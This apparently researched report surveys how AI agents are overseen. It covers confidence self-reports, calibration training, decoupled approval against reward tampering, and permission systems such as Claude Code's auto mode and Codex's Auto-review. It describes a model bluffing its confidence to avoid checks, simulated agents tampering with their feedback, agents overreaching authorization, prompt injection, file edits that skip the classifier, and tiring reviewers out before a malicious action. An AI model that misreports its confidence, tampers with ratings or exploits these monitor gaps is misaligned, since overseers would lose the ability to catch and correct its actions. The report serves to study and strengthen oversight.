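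Both methods assume that a review affects the agent only through the score. Suppose each review also adds a loss of 0.05, perhaps because the delay reduces the agent's reward for finishing. The honest report of 60% now has an expected loss of 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.29, while a report of 80% has an expected loss of 0.28 plus a negligible 0.0005, so overstating is slightly better again. Weighting the score 100 times as heavily would restore honesty unless the agent's true confidence were within about two percentage points of the 80% cut-off. Crediting the agent with 0.05 for every review would restore it completely, but the company would need to know that figure. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) develops scoring rules for forecasters who have a stake in the decision they are advising on.

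### Do language models respond to these incentives?

The deterrence threshold and the scoring results both assume an agent that responds to these payoffs. A language model can respond to them if they are part of its training reward, or if earlier training taught it to act on incentives described in its instructions. A penalty that appears only in the company's policy has no effect on the model.

The evidence on instructions is mixed. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) let leading models decline questions and warned them of severe penalties for wrong answers. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% of answers wrong, even when declining would have scored better. The paper attributes this to training that rewards any answer over none.

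Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, found a model that responded to such an incentive by exaggerating. In their game, a user can do a task herself or pay an agent to do it. The agent knows whether its chance of success is 85% or 15%, reports one of these figures, and earns a fee only if the user delegates. The user wants to delegate only if the chance is above 60%. The game lasts two rounds, so a failure in the first can cost the agent its fee in the second.

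Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium, meaning that at least one side would gain by changing strategy. If the user believed every report, she would attribute any failure after a confident report to bad luck, since even the easy tasks fail 15% of the time. The agent would then lose nothing by bluffing, so it would bluff.

In one experiment, the language model gpt-oss-120b played the agent and was told its true chance of success. When that chance was 15%, it claimed 85% on 56% of tasks. The prompt had described the model as a strategic agent whose reports need not be true and instructed it to maximize its payoff. The experiment therefore shows that the model can follow an incentive to misreport, not that it would bluff without such a prompt.

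In a second test, the model answered mathematics questions and estimated its own chance of success. It was overconfident by an average of 10 percentage points when asked directly and 19 points in the game. The average difference in confidence between its right and wrong answers also fell from 0.285 to 0.139, which made its reports less useful for finding errors.

Arghal and colleagues calculate that a trusting user would lose 68% of what she could gain by delegating to an honest agent because of the model's bluffing in the first test. Even a user who knew exactly how often the model bluffed, and discounted its reports accordingly, could recover only 29% of that loss, because the same report could now refer to an easy task or a hard one.

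An agent may have a stronger incentive to exaggerate its confidence when that confidence determines whether its decision is reviewed. In the game, the user delegates after a confident report and then sees whether the agent succeeded. In the running case, a confident report makes it less likely that anyone will check the decision.

### How training changes confidence and asking

If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing scores at least as well as admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes this criticism of the tests used to compare models and proposes stating a confidence target in their instructions. With a target of 90%, for instance, a right answer could earn 1 point, a wrong one lose 9, and "I don't know" score zero. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

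Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured how the right-or-wrong reward affects confidence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which were missing. One version received only the right-or-wrong reward, and the other received that reward minus a Brier penalty on its stated confidence. They tested both versions on these questions and on six unfamiliar datasets.

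| Model | Accuracy, familiar | Calibration error, familiar | Calibration error, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The right-or-wrong reward made confidence on unfamiliar questions less accurate and no better than chance at identifying errors. The Brier penalty improved both measures with almost no loss in the accuracy of the answers. Deliberately wrong answers given with zero confidence would avoid the penalty but earn nothing. An honest report on an answer with chance *p* of being right earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average, so the model earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right.

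Damani and colleagues knew the correct answer to every training question, but the calibration error on unfamiliar questions was still 0.21. A company that reviews 1% of decisions would have far fewer reports to score.

Rewards can also make a model more likely to answer "I don't know." *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward for that answer controlled the balance between accuracy and false answers. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

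Asking a question is harder to reward than declining to answer, because the benefit comes later. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, suggest that models may ask too little because training that rates one reply at a time cannot credit a question for what its answer makes possible. They studied a shopping assistant that must identify the item a customer means. A right choice earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each question loses 0.1. If two jackets fit the description, guessing earns nothing on average, while asking one useful question and then choosing correctly earns 0.9.

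In one method, the language model drafts both a question and an answer, and a small added component learns from the reward which to use. The language model does not change. This method chose the best number of questions more consistently than two established training methods. A company could use a similar component to adjust how often its agent asks questions without retraining the agent.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found that training made models' questions more effective. But trained models that could decide when to stop asked too few questions and missed information that a fixed number would have recovered.

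Commercial models also differ widely in how often they ask for clarification. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%. This shows that an overseer cannot judge how difficult the work is by the number of questions a model asks, though the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

### Decoupled approval

An agent may also influence the verdict on a decision the overseer reviews. A personal assistant trained on its user's satisfaction could learn to make the user easier to please instead of becoming more helpful. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a training method that removes some of the reward for this kind of influence.

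At each step, the agent samples two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, and the overseer rates the other, called the query. Training then makes the query more or less likely in future according to its rating. The executed action may distort the rating, but the distortion is as likely to benefit one query as another.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to do its task, which deserves a rating of 0.8, or to tamper with the rating system, which deserves 0.2 but adds 5 to any rating recorded at that moment. In ordinary training, the task gets 0.8 and tampering gets 5.2, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the agent still tampers on half of all steps, but regardless of which action it asks to have rated, so tampering adds an average of 2.5 to both ratings. The task then averages 3.3 and tampering 2.7, so the task still rates 0.6 higher.

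Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The simulation stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can move.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the executed action | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
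| Rewards the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval of each action, which gives the agent no reason to set up later opportunities to tamper. Decoupling reduced the tampering rate to that of an agent whose feedback was secure, even though the simulated overseer did not check for tampering. When the researchers instead added a penalty based on a trained tampering detector, the agent still tampered in 84% of episodes.

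The protection covers only the training signal. The overseer rates an action that the agent may never take, so the rating cannot stop the action it does take. Overseers may also find the queries harder to judge, because they have to imagine what the action would have led to.

The proof assumes that the overseer's approval is accurate and that tampering shifts every rating by the same amount. But some actions mainly improve their own ratings. If the company's agent persuaded its overseer that large refunds are good policy, later queries about large refunds would score higher, and decoupling would not cancel the effect. Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption about tampering too strong for many real settings, and leave open how an agent trained this way would behave in situations unlike its training.

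### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) analyses when an agent's choice to act without asking is safe for the human. At each step the agent either acts or asks, while the human decides whether to trust or oversee it. The human can change the action only if the agent asks and the human has chosen to oversee, so an agent that never asks is never corrected.

Overman and Bayati prove that if the agent gains by acting instead of asking, the human does not lose, under two conditions:

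- The game has a shared "potential", a single quantity that rises or falls by exactly as much as a player's own expected reward whenever that player changes strategy.
- Being asked more often has no separate benefit for the human.

The human benefits from being asked because reviews also train the approval predictor. An agent that ignored the value of that training would ask for review too rarely.

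The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. The result then follows almost immediately, because anything that benefits one benefits the other, but it doesn't protect against an agent that gains privately from avoiding review. A weaker result allows the agent's and the human's values to differ by up to δ. In that case, the human is guaranteed to gain from the agent's independence only when the agent gains more than 2δ.

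Overman and Bayati tested the shared reward on 144 simulated office and household tasks involving tools such as email, payments and smart locks. One task was to give guests access to a house without clear instructions about which guests or for how long. They trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and one as the human. On held-out tasks, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky states and 3.9% of safe ones. The copy playing the human chose to oversee in 99.8% of risky states and 2.7% of safe ones.

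The agent learned to tell risky states from safe ones in these tasks, but the training reward depended on knowing which states were risky. In a risky state, asking and receiving oversight also always led to a safe next step, whereas a real overseer may miss the danger.

Even at these rates, the agent would exceed the review budget in the running case. If 300 of the 100,000 weekly decisions were risky, it would request review of about 298 risky decisions and 3,900 safe ones. The overseer would receive roughly four times as many requests as it could handle, and more than nine in ten would be unnecessary.

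### Using self-reports as one signal among several

Self-reports are still worth collecting because they take little effort to collect and some models' reports are informative. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models had to say who wrote a text and how confident they were. Claude Fable 5.2 was wrong with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers, Claude Opus 5.5 in 0.4%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 5.1%. DeepSeek's confidence averaged 43%, but its accuracy was 5%. An overseer therefore has to test each model's reports separately.

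Other signals can work where the agent's reports fail. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a widely used language model that runs on people's own devices, found that agreement among several answers to the same question separated right answers from wrong ones, while the model's confidence signal did not. The company can also add signals that depend less on the agent, such as the size of a payment, whether an action is reversible, or the score of a separate classifier that ignores the agent's explanations.

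A report of doubt deserves more weight than a report of confidence, because an agent that gains from avoiding review has little reason to invent doubt. So the company could let self-reports add reviews but never remove them. Suppose it assigns 300 of its 1,000 reviews to all the decisions that can destroy data, 500 to a random sample of the rest, and 200 to decisions the agent reports as doubtful. The agent could avoid only those 200 by overstating its confidence. This approach is somewhat less efficient, because some reviews go to decisions about which an honest agent is rightly confident.

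The company can also use the random reviews to check how well reported confidence predicts errors. If 5% of decisions contain some error, 500 random reviews a week will find about 25, enough to learn within a few months whether confident decisions have fewer errors. Harmful decisions are much rarer. At a rate of 0.1%, the same reviews would find about one every two weeks, so collecting 50 examples would take about two years.

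## What do deployed agents send to people, and do people catch the errors?

In their automatic modes, widely used coding agents send only a tiny share of their actions to people for review. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex let most actions run under fixed rules and pass the rest to a separate AI model. The acting agent's own confidence therefore has little influence on which actions anyone checks. In an experiment by Anthropic, people who reviewed one approval prompt after another caught only 14% of clearly dangerous commands, while the automated check caught 89%. Automated checks do much worse when a request is ambiguous or when a harmless-looking command runs harmful code.

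### How Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions

Claude Code originally asked its user to approve every command and every change to a file. Auto mode, introduced in March 2026, replaces most of those prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files, run at once. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
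2. Edits to files inside the project run without a check, because the user can review them later through version control, which keeps earlier copies.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks the action. This tier includes shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a single yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it looks at the same material again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.

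When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. Claude Code stops and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If it is running unattended, it shuts down instead.

The classifier is a kind of approval predictor, since it judges whether the user has authorized the action. Suppose a user says "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code), and the agent tries to delete branches on a shared server. The classifier should block this no matter how sure the agent is, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

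### Withholding the agent's explanations

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Otherwise the agent could write "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier" and lead the classifier to allow a dangerous action.

Anthropic also withholds the results of tool calls from the classifier, because outsiders can plant instructions in them, an attack called prompt injection. For example, the classifier wouldn't see a web page containing instructions to send passwords to some address, but it can still block the agent's attempt to send them there if the user never mentioned that address. A separate detector scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

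The classifier did worse on overreaching actions when Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results. When given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangers but blocked things users had plainly asked for. With the chosen design, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions in which an agent overreached, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

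| Stages used | Ordinary calls blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 810 of 850 false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overreaching actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. These cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to.

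If these rates held in the running case, the classifier would block about 83 of the 100 harmful decisions each week, along with 400 harmless ones. The overseer could review all 483 and still have more than 500 reviews left for a random sample of the decisions the classifier allowed. In auto mode, by contrast, most blocks go back to the agent rather than to a person, and actions the classifier allows run without human review.

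The classifier may also share the agent's mistakes, as members of an ensemble can. At launch it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the two models that could act as the agent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

### How often do people catch a dangerous command?

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later version extended this default to every plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cites an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers as part of the case for the change.

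The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published counts imply the following overlap.

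| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode wrongly allowed (about 5%). Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the overall share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, so people who review this way are a poor backup for the classifier.

Testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit is a likely cause of the testers' decline, although those who reached 50 prompts may also have worked differently from the rest.

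In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer in the running case would approve 99.9% of decisions, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for routine commands. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous. But if people read plans more carefully than prompts, an overseer may achieve more by judging one plan than by approving the 50 commands that follow it. A good plan can still include a badly chosen command, so the riskiest commands would need their own check.

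The experiment has serious limits as a measure of human oversight. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were working on an artificial project with nothing to lose. A developer whose own database was at risk might look more closely. The catch rates also leave out false alarms, so a tester who rejected every prompt would have scored 100%. Most importantly, the experiment measured how well people notice danger while clicking through permission prompts during other work, so it doesn't show how well an overseer would judge one decision in a costly review with ten minutes to think. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

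Many users were not reviewing every command anyway. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let shell commands run without a prompt. Nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost anything, such as a rule allowing any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Auto mode suspends the broad rules, so it adds review for users who have them.

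Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The stakes were real, but users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. A model, not a person, graded the harm.

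### Ambiguous requests

Auto mode did far worse in an independent test by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. A user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when other people have jobs with similar names. A fixed rule determined which targets each request authorized.

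The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had authorized, and auto mode allowed 115 (81.0%) of those 142.

| Actions | Unauthorized actions allowed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 checked by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
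| 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The file edits show a gap in the second tier. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the project file that listed them. Auto mode exempts such edits because the user can review them later, but later review offers little protection if the file controls a live system.

This gap explains only part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the actions that reached it. The main reason is probably that the requests were harder. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized targets side by side, so the classifier had to decide exactly how far the user's consent went. Anthropic had found that most misses involved this judgment, and it warned at launch that ambiguous requests could let risky actions through. The classifier also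 receives no tool results, so it cannot read the list that shows who owns each job.

The classifier seemed to respond more to the apparent scale of an action than to whether the user had authorized it. It missed 94.4% of unauthorized actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when the request was broadest, although differences between the tasks explain part of this gap. It missed fewer unauthorized actions on high-impact systems than on low-impact ones (74.7% against 88.1%), but it also wrongly blocked more authorized actions there (34.8% against 9.2%). Compared with no permission checks, auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

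Ji and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test and warn against comparing its miss rate directly with Anthropic's. They ran each request once, with simulated tools, and used a language model to judge the actions. The model agreed with a human on 44 of 50 checked cases. They did not test human reviewers, so the result does not show that people would have done better. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

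### Harm that the command does not reveal

Some dangerous commands look exactly like safe ones. The command "make clean" runs whatever cleaning instructions a project contains, so it may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. A human or model reviewer who reads only the command cannot tell which it will do.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's auto mode on 102 tasks in which a tool the user asked for also deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the dangerous tasks without any approval step and in 62.7% with auto mode. The researchers ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, so the result reflects auto mode's design more than the quality of Anthropic's own classifier.

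They then replaced the classifier with their own system, Caper. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, gives a model a short report of what changed, and restores the earlier state if the model rejects the changes. With the same agent and reviewing model, this reduced harm from 62.7% to 6.9%.

In a separate comparison outside Claude Code, when the reviewing model had the full conversation but no report of the effects, harm occurred in 17.6% of dangerous tasks and the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, those figures fell to 7.8% and 1.0%. The report therefore reduced both misses and false alarms, which a stricter threshold alone cannot do. An overseer with a limited budget would benefit from the same kind of report. But testing in an isolated copy can't undo effects that leave the copy, such as a sent message, and a malicious tool could behave well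 until it detects that the test is over.

### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI relies more on a sandbox, an environment that limits which files an agent can change and whether it can use the network. Codex acts freely inside the sandbox and needs approval to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains how a second agent approves or refuses these requests in place of the user.

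In an illustration using 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. At these rates, the agent in the running case would try to leave the sandbox 7,200 times a week, about seven times the 1,000 actions the overseer could review, but would ask a person only 30 times. The overseer could use the other 970 reviews to check a random sample of the actions that the sandbox and Auto-review had let through.

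How much needs review depends largely on where the sandbox boundary is set. If an agent requests many routine approvals, OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation advises users to adjust the sandbox first, for instance by letting the agent write to a temporary folder.

Unlike Claude Code's classifier, Codex's reviewer can read tool results and the agent's updates to the user. OpenAI specifies that it cannot read the agent's hidden reasoning. With this access, the reviewer could check who owns a job before allowing the agent to cancel it. But it also reads text that the agent or an attacker may have written to influence it.

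In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code or steal data. It also approved about 99% of a sample of actions that users had approved. It therefore rarely interrupts people, but this agreement is weak evidence of good judgment if users approve prompts by reflex. Trębacz and colleagues report that red teams, who attack a system to find its faults, misled Auto-review into approving commands, and warn that it does not protect against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmless-looking request or do harm inside the sandbox.

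Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to compare the two products on 72 prompt injections, with ten attempts at each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. However, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models without auto mode, so the comparison reflects the underlying models more than their reviewers. Auto-review did help GPT-5.6 Sol, since 19.03% of the attacks succeeded without it. The programmer Simon Willison thinks auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage.

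### When agents stop and when users interrupt

People can also oversee an agent by interrupting it, and the agent can stop to ask a question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studied millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's public API. According to The Decoder's summary, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Claude Code stopped to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on the simplest.

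New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, users did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%, where a turn is a stretch of work that may include many actions. Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each step in advance, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong.

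| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add missing context or correct it | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
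| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

When Claude Code stopped, it was asking for approval only about one time in nine. Most of the other times it wanted information or a preference, so counting stops greatly overstates how often an agent asks a person to judge a risky action. The counts also don't show whether Claude Code stopped at the right moments. In HiL-Bench, where researchers knew what information was missing from each task, agents often carried on without asking for it.

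### Can more review make a system less safe?

If reviewers become less attentive with each request, sending them more decisions can reduce the number of harmful ones they catch. Turan explored this with a computer model in which the reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. If C is 25, reliability is 60% at the 45th request and reaches its minimum at the 65th.

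Turan applied this model to 125 hand-labelled agent actions, many chosen to be hard to judge. An automated guard scored each action for risk and sent those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer. A low threshold overloaded the reviewer, and a high one let too many dangerous actions run without review.

| Requests before fatigue (C) | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything goes for review |
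|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The shape of this curve comes from Turan's assumption that reliability falls as the number of requests rises, not from a human trial. The model also starts with a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early on.

Anthropic's figures suggest that, in practice, a reviewer who is sent more harmful actions could catch fewer of them if they arrive among many more requests. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 requests of a session and 5% after that. If a guard sends only 50 requests, 20 of them harmful, the reviewer would catch 3.4 harmful actions on average. If it sends 500 requests, with 30 harmful ones spread evenly among them, the reviewer would catch only 1.9.

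The order of requests also matters. An overseer who reviews past actions from a list can look at the riskiest first, before the other reviews reduce their attention. At an approval gate, requests arrive in the order the agent acts, so a dangerous one may follow hundreds of routine ones.

An attacker could tire the reviewer with many harmless actions before attempting a malicious one. In Turan's simulation with C set to 25, a guard that sends 88% of routine actions for review generates 44 requests from 50 harmless actions. After those requests, the reviewer has about a 40% chance of approving the malicious action. If the guard sends only 26% of routine actions, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer begins to tire. But the lower rate only delays the attack. After about 250 harmless actions, the reviewer approves the malicious one about 80% of the time under either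 policy.
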